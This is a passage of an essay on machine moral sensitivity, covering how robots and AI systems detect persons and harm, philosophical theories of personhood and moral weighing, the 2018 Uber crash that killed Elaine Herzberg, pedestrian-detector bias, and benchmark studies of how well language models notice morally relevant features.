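People's perception of minds also depends on their moral reactions. LiveScience's *Don't Hurt That Robot! How Morality Muddles Perception of a Mind* describes experiments at Harvard in which people attributed more of a mind to robots, corpses and a permanently vegetative patient when somebody deliberately harmed them. In one story, a corrupt nurse starved the patient. Swiderska and Kuester found that people attributed less of a mind to harmful robots than to benevolent ones. A detector trained on people's reports of minds would therefore learn some of their moral verdicts,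 as would one trained on their reports of harm. If people also attribute less of a mind to harmful humans, the detector might register less of a mind in a confused patient who had just hit a nurse.

### What makes someone a person?

Better cues would not settle what they should be evidence of. Philosophers disagree about this, and each answer would require a detector to look for something different.

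Many accounts of personhood start with sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A machine detecting sentience would look for winces, cries and guarded movements, and for a nervous system that could produce pain. Inferring pain from these signs is fairly reliable for a human or a dog, whose bodies and behaviour resemble those of beings we already know to feel pain. It is much less reliable for a conversational AI, which has learned from human writing how people describe pain and could produce the same words whether or not it felt anything.

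Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, prefer a criterion from the political philosopher John Rawls, on which persons are beings with two moral powers. The first is the capacity for a sense of justice, roughly the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The second is the capacity for a conception of the good, which is the ability to form, revise and pursue an idea of what is worthwhile in life. They argue that neither power requires sentience, so a machine that felt nothing could in principle be a person. They don't think current AI systems have these powers, or that future ones will develop them unless somebody sets out to build them in.

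Defenders of sentience will object that this ignores the most important question, whether a being can suffer. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that we owe people much more than good feelings, and that we would wrong an artificial person if we treated it as merely sentient. They add that almost everyone accepts that pigs are sentient, yet this does little to protect them. The first reply is stronger, because the second describes how people treat pigs, not how they should.

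The two powers would hardly help the delivery robot decide whom to avoid hurting. The guide dog has neither, and the patient in a coma may no longer have them. They also take a long time to show. Rawls has in mind a person who exercises them "over a complete life", and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that a language model that runs for only a few minutes might be sentient but is much less clearly a person. A robot that passes a bed in four seconds could not observe these powers. They are more relevant to deciding whose refusal the robot must respect, but a hospital would do better to enter that information in advance.

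Even if engineers built an artificial person, recognising it would not be enough to know how to treat it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar tentatively favour accepting such systems as persons while rethinking what people and machines would owe one another. They note that an AI would differ from a human in several ways, including its conditions for continued existence. A list of harms based on human injuries, such as punctures and burns, would therefore be little help in protecting it.

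### Relations before properties

Arguments from sentience and from the two powers take the same form. We establish that a being has a certain property, add the premise that anything with that property has moral status, and conclude that the being has moral status. Coeckelbergh (2013), in *The Moral Standing of Machines*, doubts both premises, arguing that we can't observe properties such as the capacity to suffer and have no authoritative book of values to tell us which properties matter.

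He adds that this reasoning can't explain how people behave. Elderly people stroke Paro, a care robot shaped like a baby seal, and talk to it as they would to a pet or a baby. Robot owners usually know that they have a machine. On the standard view they are making a mistake, but Coeckelbergh thinks their experience should be taken seriously. In his relational approach, moral status arises from the relations between people and the entities they meet, and depends on how those entities appear to them in a particular place and culture.

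Coeckelbergh reports that the philosopher David Gunkel compares this with the ethics of Emmanuel Levinas, for whom the moral relation comes before any inquiry into what a thing is. The other person's "face" appeals to my responsibility, and I must respond before examining her properties. Levinas applied this only to humans. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel are open to extending it to animals and machines, though Coeckelbergh does not claim that robots ought to count as others in this sense. He says it is an open question whether they can have a "face".

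A detector based on this view would look for relations, such as someone calling the thing in the bed "she", bringing it flowers or sitting up with it at night. These signs are much easier to observe than pain, and relying on them would protect the patient in a coma, whose family visits every day. But the robot would then give more weight to a well-loved toy seal than to a patient who has no visitors. Coeckelbergh could answer that he never proposed to count visitors, and that some ways of seeing an entity are better than others. But he also holds that we can't settle which are better before we meet the particular case, and a hospital has to settle much of this before the robot's first round.

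Coeckelbergh's relational account is also difficult to apply to machines, because in it humans ascribe moral status, and a camera that records a face has not obviously responded to it. Whether a machine would need consciousness to respond to a face is a separate dispute. In the meantime, the relational view gives some support to Greenberg's idea that the robot should consult the people in the scene.

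These disagreements have little effect for ordinary patients. The man by the window can suffer, has a sense of justice and matters to the people around him, so a robot that recognised him as a living human would be right on every view. For machines now in use, detecting humans is a harder problem than choosing between these views.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car's sensors detected her in good time, but the car did not recognise her as a pedestrian (WLRN, *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, 2019). The accident report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) shows what went wrong after that detection.

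The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. The car's lidar, which measures distance with laser light, then registered an unknown object. Over the next few seconds the classification changed to vehicle, alternated several times between vehicle and unknown object, changed to bicycle, and returned to unknown object. The software never classified her as a pedestrian.

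The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and the usual goal of objects in its class, but it ignored the previous positions whenever it changed the object's class. It therefore repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object, and predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel along the next lane.

The software did not predict that she would be fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then delayed any braking for a second, because Uber's engineers were worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. By then the car could no longer avoid her, and it hit her at 39 miles an hour. Its designers had not programmed it to brake hard just to soften a collision.

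Correct classification might well have saved her, because the software could predict a path across the road for someone it had continuously classified as a pedestrian. But the car could have stopped without identifying her as a person. When it was 3.9 seconds away, it had about 74 metres of road left, and it could have stopped in a little over 40 metres within the braking limits its engineers had set. Anything that size moving across the road was a reason to slow down. The designers had made the car's response depend too heavily on which of a few labels the software chose, and had no good plan for an object that might be a person.

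The crash also had human causes. The safety operator in the driving seat was streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB found that Uber rarely checked what its operators were doing. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it keeps an object's previous positions when its label changes, and brakes hard even when it can't avoid a collision.

### Who gets missed

Other detectors miss some groups of people more often than others. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight pedestrian detectors on street photographs taken from cars. On average, the detectors missed 43.9 per cent of the children and 23.8 per cent of the adults. At night they missed 63.2 per cent of the children and 37.7 per cent of the adults. The gap probably arises partly because children take up less of the picture, and small objects are harder to detect. The photographs included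 only 591 children, but the gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset.

Li and colleagues found no overall gap between men and women by day, but at night the detectors missed 36.6 per cent of women and 33.2 per cent of men. For skin tone, the average difference was less than half a percentage point and not significant, with light-skinned pedestrians missed slightly more often. Other researchers have found that detectors do worse on people with darker skin, particularly in poor light. The evidence of a gap is therefore much more consistent for age than for skin tone. All these figures are for research detectors that are now several years old, so we can't use them to estimate how often cars on the road today miss a child.

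In a follow-up on posture, *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on about 195,000 images of pedestrians from 31 European cities. The detectors were biased against people with their legs together, people with straight elbows and people seen from the side. The side view is the most worrying, since that is how a driver sees someone crossing the road. Hiding a person's lower body impaired detection more than hiding the head did, which matters when someone steps out from behind a parked car that may hide their legs.

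The most accurate detector in the follow-up, Cascade R-CNN, also had the smallest biases, so accuracy and fairness may improve together, though not always by every measure of fairness. In the earlier study, a detector of the same type missed only 5.1 per cent of adults but 26.6 per cent of children. The gap in percentage points was close to the average for all eight detectors, but this detector was about five times as likely to miss a child as an adult.

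A self-driving car may detect pedestrians and still not treat them equally. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) tested general-purpose AI models on whether to give way, a decision in which human drivers are known to show racial and gender bias. As its title indicates, a car that relies on such models can end up with the same biases, which a better person detector would not correct.

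### Missed persons and false alarms

Engineers can nearly always make a detector miss fewer people by accepting weaker evidence, but it will then report more people who aren't there. One detector that Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested, ALFNet, missed 7 per cent of pedestrians when they accepted all its detections, and 61 per cent when they accepted only those with a confidence score of at least 0.75.

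Missing a person is morally very different from raising a false alarm, though an engineer who simply counts mistakes gives them equal weight. If the robot mistakes the sleeping patient for a heap of pillows and shoves her bed, she suffers the consequences, even though she had no say in how cautious the robot should be. If she falls, the injury may be permanent. The mannequin isn't wronged when the robot mistakes it for a patient. A missed person can also be wronged without being injured, for instance if the robot puts its boxes on her legs as though she were furniture.

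When a machine mistakes an object for a person, the false alarm harms other people. A nurse loses time when she comes to check on a mannequin, and a passenger may hurt his neck when a car brakes for a plastic bag. If false alarms happen often enough, people stop responding to them or, like Uber's engineers, design the machine to wait before acting. If a robot mistook a tablet running a conversational AI for a person, the harm might be greater than a few lost minutes, because the robot might divide its help between the tablet and the patient.

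How much evidence a robot should require before treating something as a person therefore depends on what the robot is about to do. It should need very little evidence to avoid the bed with the blanket, because going around it takes only a few seconds.

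## How could harm and personhood be combined and weighed?

If an engineer knows how much harm each kind of mistake does, she can calculate how much evidence a hospital robot should need before it treats a shape as a person. Suppose that treating a person as an object does 99 units of harm, and treating an object as a person does 1. If the chance that the shape is a person is p, the expected harm is 99p from treating it as an object and 1 − p from treating it as a person. These are equal when p is 0.01, so the robot should treat the shape as a person whenever p is higher than that, even though about 99 of every 100 shapes just above that threshold will be objects.

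The threshold is the penalty for a false alarm divided by the sum of the penalties for a false alarm and a miss, so it changes with the task. If the robot could protect a possible patient only by calling a nurse away from an emergency, the penalty for a false alarm might be 33 instead of 1, and the threshold would rise to 0.25. A shape with a 10 per cent chance of being a patient would then no longer meet the threshold.

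The calculation needs the ratio of 99 to 1 and an accurate value of p, and both are hard to get. The ratio expresses how much of other people's time is worth losing to prevent an injury, which no detector can supply. If p is accurate, about ten of every 1,000 shapes that the robot rates at 1 per cent should be people. The pedestrian detectors that Li and colleagues tested missed children far more often than adults. A hospital detector with the same weakness might rate a small child under a blanket at 0.5 per cent when the true chance was 5 per cent. The robot would then treat the child as bedding, even though it had applied its threshold correctly.

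The threshold determines how the robot should treat the shape, but the robot also needs a rule for combining its detections when it has to choose between actions that each put somebody at some risk. It could add the scores from its detectors, multiply them, veto any action that is too risky, or treat each detection as a reason that further facts can defeat.

### Adding and multiplying

Suppose the robot gives every action a person score and a harm score, each between 0 and 1, and adds them. Crushing a man's hand scores 1 + 1 = 2. Crushing the mannequin's hand scores 0 + 1 = 1, as if someone had been hurt half as badly. Passing the nurse at a safe distance also scores 1, because she is certainly a person, even though nothing happens to her.

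Giving the two scores different weights doesn't help. Any positive weight on the harm score penalizes the robot for damaging the mannequin, and any positive weight on the person score penalizes it for being near a nurse. The hospital may well want the robot to avoid damaging the mannequin because it cost money, but that is a reason to protect property and needs its own entry.

Multiplying the scores gives 1 for the man's hand and 0 for the other two cases. This is right because an injury matters in the relevant way only if it happens to somebody.

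Suppose the robot is taking medicine to a patient at the far end of the ward. It can squeeze past the bed with the blanket (path A), pass close behind the nurse (path B), or stop and wait for help. In the table, p is the chance that the option affects a person, q is the chance that it would harm that person, and s is the severity of the harm from 0 to 100. All the numbers are invented.

| Option | p | q | s | p × q | Expected harm (p × q × s) |
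|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A, past the blanket | 0.1 | 0.3 | 100 | 0.03 | 3 |
| Path B, past the nurse | 0.99 | 0.05 | 10 | about 0.05 | about 0.5 |
| Stopping, which delays the medicine | 1 | 0.2 | 40 | 0.2 | 8 |

Path B is the better choice under multiplication. Path A would be better only if the robot were more than 98 per cent sure that nobody was under the blanket, or if a collision with the nurse were about six times as severe as the table assumes.

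Addition is still useful when an action affects several people. *How do we Develop Ethically Aware AI?* (Luthra, 2018) describes an early program called Jeremy that used both multiplication and addition. For each person an action would affect, Jeremy multiplied the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure, on a scale from −2 to 2, by its duration and its probability. It then added up the results for everyone and recommended the action with the highest total. The user had to type in the possible actions, the people affected and the amounts, since Jeremy detected none of these itself.

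Multiplying probability by severity can hide differences that people care about. A 1 per cent chance of a harm with severity 100 has the same expected harm as a certain harm with severity 1, so the robot would be indifferent between a stubbed toe and a small risk of crushing a patient, whereas most people would choose the stubbed toe. The designer could make the robot more cautious by rating grave injuries at 1,000 instead of 100, but would then be using the severity scale to express an attitude to risk.

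### The algebra of dyadic morality

Multiplication also has some support from dyadic morality, the psychological theory that people judge acts against a template of an agent harming a vulnerable patient. Varshney (2026), in *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality*, writes the theory as a formula for how wrong an act seems:

W = k(A × P × H)^α

Here *A* is the agent's perceived intentionality, *P* is the patient's perceived vulnerability, and *H* is how far the action seems to cause harm. If any of them is zero, the act doesn't seem wrong. Varshney's example is damage to a rock, for which *P* is zero, as it would be for the mannequin. The number *k* is larger for acts that break a taboo, and *α* measures how readily a community becomes outraged. Changing *α* widens or narrows the gap between two acts, but if *k* is the same for both, it can't change which seems worse.

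Varshney adds further operations to represent the ways in which people depart from neutral reasoning about causes:

- In typecasting, people who see someone as a powerful agent find it harder to see the same person as vulnerable, which is why villains with unhappy childhoods get little sympathy.
- In completion, people fill in a missing part of the template. They blame the government or fate for suffering that has no obvious culprit, and name society as the victim of a victimless crime.
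- People also infer intentions from results. If a chief executive who cares only about profit starts a programme that damages the environment, people say that he damaged it intentionally. If the programme happens to help the environment, they say that he didn't mean to help.
- In node collapse, people merge a crowd into a single agent or patient, and each member gets only a fraction of the whole group's agency or vulnerability.

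Varshney doesn't claim to contribute to moral theory, defend dyadic morality against its rivals or offer evidence that it is true. The paper describes the theory's inferences as retroactive rather than prescriptive, but then proposes using the algebra prescriptively in AI safety policies. A language model would identify and rate the agent, patient and harm in a situation, and the formula would calculate the wrongness.

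People tend to feel less for each victim as the number of victims grows. Describing this bias is useful to psychologists, but building it into a robot could be dangerous. On a ward with 20 patients, node collapse would give each patient a twentieth of the group's vulnerability, so the robot might take less care of each one because the ward was full.

The notation also needs correcting before anyone programs it. Varshney explains typecasting as a trade-off between a person's agency and that same person's vulnerability. But his equation for it makes *A* inversely proportional to *P*, and in the wrongness formula these letters describe two different people. Taken literally, this would make *A* × *P* constant, so the victim's vulnerability would not affect how wrong an act was.

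Even a corrected formula would not suit the robot, because it measures how wrong an act seems, which depends partly on what the agent intended. If a patient is about to slip on a wet floor, *A* and *W* are both zero, but the robot should still warn him. The robot can instead use the product of vulnerability and harm, which is close to the calculation in the table.

### Vetoes

A hospital that doesn't want its robot to trade one person's risk against another's could forbid any act by the robot for which p × q is above 0.02. This rule blocks both paths, so the robot stops, even though stopping has the largest expected harm of the three options, about 16 times that of path B. The rule applies only to what the robot does, so it leaves out the risk to the patient waiting for his medicine.

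Extending the veto to stopping would forbid all three options. Luthra retells an Asimov story about a robot in this position. The robot can read minds, and it knows that solving a problem that has defeated two mathematicians will hurt their pride, but that withholding the solution they badly need will hurt them too. Because either choice would violate the rule against harming humans, the robot breaks down.

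The philosopher Jonathan Dancy gives a general account of the difficulty in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. He distinguishes absolute principles, under which every act of a certain type is wrong overall, from contributory principles, under which being of that type only counts against an act. If two absolute principles conflict in a case, at least one of them must be false. Contributory principles can conflict and both be true, but they don't specify how to weigh the competing considerations.

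The hospital could improve its veto by restricting it to serious harms, such as those with a severity of at least 50. That would block path A but leave path B open, and the robot could then choose among the remaining options by expected harm. The restricted veto would still protect the patient under the blanket from a serious risk that pure multiplication could allow. If the robot only added up harms and benefits, bringing enough other patients their newspapers a minute earlier could justify that risk.

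The rule also has a weakness, because it applies to each act separately. A robot could run a 1.9 per cent risk of seriously injuring somebody on every trip without ever breaking it. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one serious injury in 100 trips would be about 85 per cent.

### Facts that defeat a harm

The nurse's injection is a problem for all the rules so far. The needle will certainly pierce a person's skin and hurt him, so p and q are both 1. If a brief pain has a severity of 2, the expected harm is 2, about four times that of path B. A veto on p × q would forbid the injection. The robot lacks other relevant facts, such as that the man has agreed to the injection and needs the drug.

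A defeater is a fact that cancels or reverses the moral force of something the robot has detected. Consent is the most familiar example. The drug's benefits could not replace consent, since an injection the nurse forced on a competent patient might do him just as much good. Defeaters can also have defeaters of their own. The man's agreement doesn't count if he was too confused to understand the question, or if the syringe contains a different drug. *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* describes a verdict that reverses twice. Breaking a promise seems wrong until we learn that it was necessary to save a life, and then seems wrong again when we learn that many more people died as a result.

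The robot should keep the patient's pain in its record even after it finds that he consented to the injection. The drug's benefits outweigh the pain, but the pain still counts against the injection, because if two needles would work equally well, the nurse should use the one that hurts less. Consent removed a different objection, which was that she had no right to pierce his skin.

The philosopher Marcello Guarini argues for a similar distinction using three versions of a case in which a large man is stuck in the only exit from a cave. In the first, the people behind him can get out only by killing him. In the second, they can get out by gravely wounding him, and in the third, they need only ask him to make an effort. Killing him is morally much more like wounding him than like asking him. If saving everyone's lives cancelled the objection to killing him, killing him would be as unobjectionable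 as asking him, and the two cases should seem alike. Guarini concludes that the objection to killing him remains, even if the lives saved outweigh it.

He also describes facts that change a reason's strength without cancelling it. For example, a bank robber's killing of the tellers is worse if he planned it in detail. In a war of self-defence, planning how to fight within the laws of war may make the killing less bad, because it keeps the killing under control. A robot that had learned only that planning makes harm worse would misjudge the second case.

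Hooker, a critic of Dancy, suggests that we don't need a separate category for facts that enable, disable or modify reasons. An engineer could follow this advice by building a single detector for "piercing someone who has not agreed to it" instead of a needle detector and a separate consent check. The robot would behave the same way, but someone would have to rebuild the detector whenever the hospital changed its consent rules.

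### Duties that give way to one another

Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, gave the classic account of moral reasons that can outweigh one another. Ross's prima facie duty is a feature that would make an act one's actual duty if no other morally significant feature were present. If I have promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose but could prevent a serious accident by breaking the promise, I have a prima facie duty to keep it and a stronger one to prevent the accident.

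Ross listed seven kinds of prima facie duty, without claiming that the list was complete. Fidelity is keeping promises and not lying, reparation is making up for one's wrongs, and gratitude is returning services. Justice concerns whether people get the happiness they deserve. Beneficence is improving other people's condition, self-improvement is improving one's own, and non-maleficence is not injuring others. Ross offered no formula for deciding between these duties. He thought we have to study the situation until we form "the considered opinion (it is never more)" that one duty is the most pressing.

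Ross thought the duty not to injure people is generally more binding than the duty to help them, since we shouldn't kill one person to keep another alive. In the table, harm from a late dose counts in the same way as harm from a collision. If Ross is right, the robot should perhaps give less weight to harm from stopping. Path B would still be preferable unless harm through inaction counted less than about a sixteenth as much as harm through action. The lower weight may also be wrong here, because the robot has already taken on the job of delivering the medicine.

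Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen turned Ross's theory into a program called W.D., which Luthra also describes. For each possible action, the user rates how far it satisfies or violates each of the seven duties, from −2 to 2. The program multiplies each rating by a weight for that duty, adds up the results and recommends the action with the highest total. The weights all start at 1, and the program adjusts them when the user corrects a recommendation.

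Adding makes sense in this program because a broken promise counts against an action whether or not anybody is hurt. It failed for person and harm scores because an injury without a victim doesn't count at all. The program is still more rigid than Ross, who thought that how binding a duty was depended on the circumstances. Once the program has finished learning, each duty has the same weight in every case.

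### Can a reason change sides?

Dancy goes further than Ross, holding that a feature that counts against one action may count in favour of another and make no difference to a third. The fact that an act is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it in protest against a law that interferes in private life. Tsu, in *Reason Holism, Individuation and Embeddedness*, explains the view with the example of a lie, which is normally wrong but may be called for in a bluffing game.

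This would be a problem for every rule that always counts harm against an action. Suppose a doctor pricks the foot of a man who may have damaged his spine, and everyone is relieved when he winces. A robot that always counted a wince against whatever caused it would misjudge the pinprick. Dancy's opponents can reply that the pain is still slightly bad, and that the man's having feeling in his foot is a separate feature, which is good. If we describe features finely enough, many apparent reversals turn out to be cases of one feature outweighing another, though this is less clearly true of the lie in the game.

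Berker (2007) argues that particularists such as Dancy have no coherent notion of a reason, because they deny that we can state in finite terms either when a feature gives a reason or how the reasons in a case combine. Lechler, in *Do Particularists Have a Coherent Notion of a Reason for Action?*, replies that they can legitimately speak of reasons without showing that reasons always contribute in a fixed direction. Whoever is right about this, any program is finite, so if Dancy's view is correct, every program will misjudge some cases.

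### Guarini's neural networks

Dancy has suggested that artificial neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral rules. Luthra describes a 2006 experiment in which Guarini tested this idea by training a small network on 22 cases where Jack or Jill killed the other or allowed the other to die. Some cases included a motive or a consequence. Sixty students in Guarini's ethics class had judged the cases acceptable or unacceptable.

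The network responded plausibly to most of the new cases, including suicides, which were not among its training examples. But it classified as acceptable a case in which Jill kills Jack out of revenge and many innocent lives are saved, which the students had rejected. Its training examples included no case with both a motive and a consequence. After Guarini added six such examples, the network classified the revenge case correctly.

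Guarini says that the network's behaviour fits moral rules, such as "killing always counts against an act", although the network does not consult them. The Earth's motion fits the law of gravity in the same way, whereas a judge consults the law. Particularists can therefore say that the network learned without using moral rules, and their opponents can say that its behaviour still fits them.

Guarini later trained a network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 to argue that reasons keep their direction. The network classified a bare killing, which was not in its training data, as impermissible. When he replaced the verb with a meaningless signal and added that the act freed someone from an imposed burden, the network classified the case as permissible. The two features seemed to pull in opposite directions. When both were present, the network's final output was "impermissible", but its internal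 representation lay closer to those of the permissible cases. Guarini's explanation is that each feature kept its direction throughout the network while their relative strength changed from one layer to the next.

On this view, moral reasons have a fixed direction but a variable weight. This places the view between Dancy's position and a fixed sum, in which the weights are also fixed and we could judge any case just by adding them up. Guarini adds that a principle is usable in reasoning only if someone can state the conditions under which it applies. A hospital computer could store thousands of conditions, but the staff who had to check them could not keep them all in mind.

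The experiments are better evidence about these networks than about morality. A network trained on verdicts in which a feature changed direction would presumably learn the change, and none of the features Guarini describes resembles a bluffing game. He accepts that another way of measuring distance might have grouped the cases differently. People had also detected the features in advance, since the network received words such as "kills" and "revenge" rather than pictures of a struggle.

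### Does weighing bring theory back?

Multiplication and the original veto produced different instructions for the robot from the same detections. The disagreement is about morality, so a better camera would not settle it. Choosing the lowest total of expected harm is a consequentialist rule, one that judges actions only by their results. Jeremy's builders were open about using such a rule and named the system after the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham. A veto resembles what philosophers call a constraint, a limit on what someone may do even to bring about a better result. Weighing reasons that can defeat one another is close to Ross's theory.

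Defenders of the sensitivity-first approach can accept all this, because they said that theory should come in after detection, as it does here. A more serious difficulty is that the choice of rule affects what the robot needs to detect. The first veto used p × q and ignored severity. Multiplication needs a single scale for comparing a bruised nurse with a late dose, and defeaters require records of who agreed to what. An engineer who built the detectors before anyone had chosen a rule might find that they measured the wrong things.

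If the detectors reported a bruise, a broken hip or a missed dose without scoring it, people with different theories could each decide how severe it was. But the detectors would then have to record more than any single rule required.

Sometimes the robot won't need a rule. If one corridor is empty and the other passes a crowded bed, every rule in this section favours the empty one. In the ward example, the best option may not be in the table. The robot could ask the nurse what is under the blanket, or ask her to step aside, and either would take a few seconds.

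### Letting the user set the weights

Catrin Misselhorn, a philosopher who works on machine ethics, proposes instead that an elder care robot learn how to weigh values from the person it looks after (*A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, 2019). Its designers would interview older people about what matters to them in care, then write scenarios in which those values conflict. They would program the robot to recognise these values and give it to a user, who would choose between options in the scenarios. The robot would build a profile of the user's values from these choices and keep adjusting it as the user commented on its decisions.

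In one of her scenarios, a person has not moved for some time. Someone who is afraid of collapsing alone may be glad if the robot checks on her, while someone who cares more about her independence may find it a nuisance. Under the threshold formula, a user's profile would change how likely a collapse must be before the robot checks. If one user rates a missed collapse at 99 and a needless interruption at 1, the robot should check on her when the chance of a collapse reaches 1 per cent. If another user rates them at 90 and 10, it should wait until the chance is 10 per cent.

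Misselhorn developed the design partly in response to an earlier care system by Anderson and Anderson, which used the principles of autonomy, beneficence and non-maleficence and relied on ethical experts to say how to apply them. She objects that philosophers disagree too much for anyone to defer to their expertise, that three principles are too few, and that the rules are the same for every user, even though two people with the same illness may reasonably want different things from a robot.

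Misselhorn's design relies on a theory of value, the capabilities approach of the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, which lists what people need for well-being and are morally entitled to, such as bodily health and the chance to form their own idea of a good life. The user decides how much each value counts, but the theory helps determine which values there are. Misselhorn has good reason to keep it, since some older people have come to believe that they don't deserve much, and a robot that learned only from their choices would give them little. She suggests discussing such preferences in focus groups instead of simply recording them.

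Much of the design's appeal also comes from its setting, a private home with one mentally competent user. She says it is not meant for care homes and would be wrong for self-driving cars, because they endanger people other than their owners. The hospital ward has the same problem, because a patient's authority to decide how much risk to run for his own privacy doesn't extend to the risk the robot imposes on the nurse.

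### What harm and personhood leave out

Letting users set the weights doesn't help with a value the robot never detects. Of the seven duties on Ross's list, detectors for harm and persons help most with non-maleficence, somewhat with beneficence, and much less with the other five.

Suppose two patients ask for water every evening, and the robot always serves the one nearer the door first. The other waits ten minutes longer but is not harmed. Reversing the order would not shorten the total wait, so a rule that only adds up harm gives the robot no reason to take turns. The second patient could still fairly complain that he is always last.

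Promises are harder still, because they depend on the past. The robot may have promised to bring the man by the window a newspaper at nine, though another patient would enjoy it just as much. Ross says that when the good on both sides is equal, we should keep the promise. He objected that the theory that we should simply produce the most good treats other people only as possible beneficiaries, when they may also be our creditors, our friends or people we have made promises to. The robot could not tell which patient was expecting the newspaper by looking at them through its camera, however closely it looked.

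## How well do current AI systems notice what matters morally?

A language model asked whether it is wrong to leave a bedridden patient without water all day will probably say yes. But whoever wrote the question has already picked out the relevant facts from everything else that happened on the ward, and the word "wrong" signals that there is a moral issue. A correct answer is evidence of good judgment, but not that a robot passing the bed would notice anything wrong.

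Most tests of morality in AI systems ask for verdicts, but a test of moral sensitivity has to let the model find the morally relevant facts itself. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a related worry, that a model may produce acceptable answers by imitating how people talk about morality.

### The feature problem

*Position* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026), a critique of how researchers evaluate moral reasoning in AI, uses the term "feature problem" for working out which aspects of a situation are morally relevant. No general method for solving it exists, and nobody has a unified computational account of how people solve it.

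One partial method, from Joseph Kwon and colleagues, is to prompt language models to extract the salient information from several variations of a scenario. According to Kierans and colleagues, this works in controlled settings but doesn't generalise to new situations. A delivery robot would also have trouble using this method, because the robot meets one situation at a time and has no variations to compare.

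Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, also have this problem, because they cover only the features their designers foresaw. If the designers of a hospital benchmark thought of needles and falls but not of thirst, a model that ignored a thirsty patient would lose no marks. Kierans and colleagues compare nine benchmarks of moral reasoning and give three partial credit for testing whether a model can tell what is morally salient.

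One proposed remedy is to describe moral theories more formally, since many theories specify what is relevant. This reverses the order recommended by the sensitivity-first approach, which puts sensitivity before theory. The remedy would also solve only part of the problem. A machine could use a theory to narrow its search to things like suffering or broken promises, but it would still have to recognize suffering when, for example, a blanket covers the person.

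### Written cases without the clues

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested whether language models can find morally relevant features that nobody has pointed out. They argue that the short cases in most benchmarks "pre-highlight" these features. The cases leave out irrelevant details such as the weather and the furniture, use verbs such as "steal" and "lie", and end with a choice between two options. Readers also expect every detail in a short story to be there for a reason.

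In the first experiment, six models assessed 12 cases from published research. Each model had to list the morally relevant features, weight them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. Members of the public answered the same questions, and 590 other people then compared the answers in pairs. Four of the six models did significantly better than the human respondents at identifying the features, and none did significantly worse on any of the five tasks.

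The second experiment used 12 new cases from an unpublished collection. Kilov and colleagues had the morally loaded language removed and the relevant facts hidden among irrelevant ones. Another 586 people judged the answers. The table converts the statistical results for identifying features into the chance that a judge would prefer the model's answer to the human one.

| Model | Published cases | New cases with irrelevant detail |
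|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |

In the new cases, two models went from better than people to worse at finding the morally relevant features, and two others lost their advantage. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash were also significantly worse than people at weighting those features. But all six models gave reasons and reached conclusions about as well as people did, so the weakness was in finding and weighing the features rather than in reasoning from them. Professional philosophers did no better than the public on any of these tasks, which suggests that knowing moral theory doesn't help much with noticing what matters morally, or that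 the judges could not recognise the difference.

The experiment is less conclusive than the "striking reversal" that Kilov and colleagues report. Half of the models did no worse than people on the new cases. The researchers also picked the best of several human answers to each case, but used each model's first answer. This was unfair to the models, but it was equally unfair in both experiments, so it can't easily explain the drop in their performance. The change of cases might explain it, since each experiment used only 12. GPT-4o also rewrote the new cases, which may have made them easier for that model.

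More importantly, the instructions asked every model to look for moral features, so the experiment shows how well the models do this when asked, but not whether they would do it unprompted.

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that irrelevant detail is the main difficulty. Its automated procedure adds noise to moral cases in three ways without changing what is at stake, then compares the meaning of a model's answers before and after. The noise affected the format and level of detail of the answers more than their moral content. However, this method measures only consistency, so a model that missed the same moral feature both times would still appear stable.

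How a case is worded may matter more than how much irrelevant detail it contains. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that large models often overreact to particular linguistic cues but hardly change their judgments in cases where people change theirs a great deal. This would help explain the results of Kilov and colleagues, whose second experiment removed such cues.

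*The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) tested how well models identify the moral concerns, such as care or fairness, that a piece of text expresses. General-purpose models missed many of them unless the instructions pushed them to find more. Better prompts helped only slightly and inconsistently, and could not reliably replace training a model on the task.

### Training a model to find moral errors

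In *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to provide such training, basing its steps on psychologists' definitions of moral sensitivity. In one example, a model rejects a call to shoot immigrants but may accept a suggestion to donate a boat so they can go home. Both remarks are hostile, but the second contains no word a model could learn to avoid.

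They wrote two training routines. For openly offensive language, the model learns to find the offensive words and take them out. For remarks whose meaning is only implied, it learns to work through five steps:

1. Identify the actions that the remark mentions or implies.
2. Work out the consequences of those actions.
3. Connect the consequences with "moral foundations", a psychological theory's list of basic moral concerns.
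4. Decide whether the remark agrees with those foundations.
5. Revise whatever made it objectionable.

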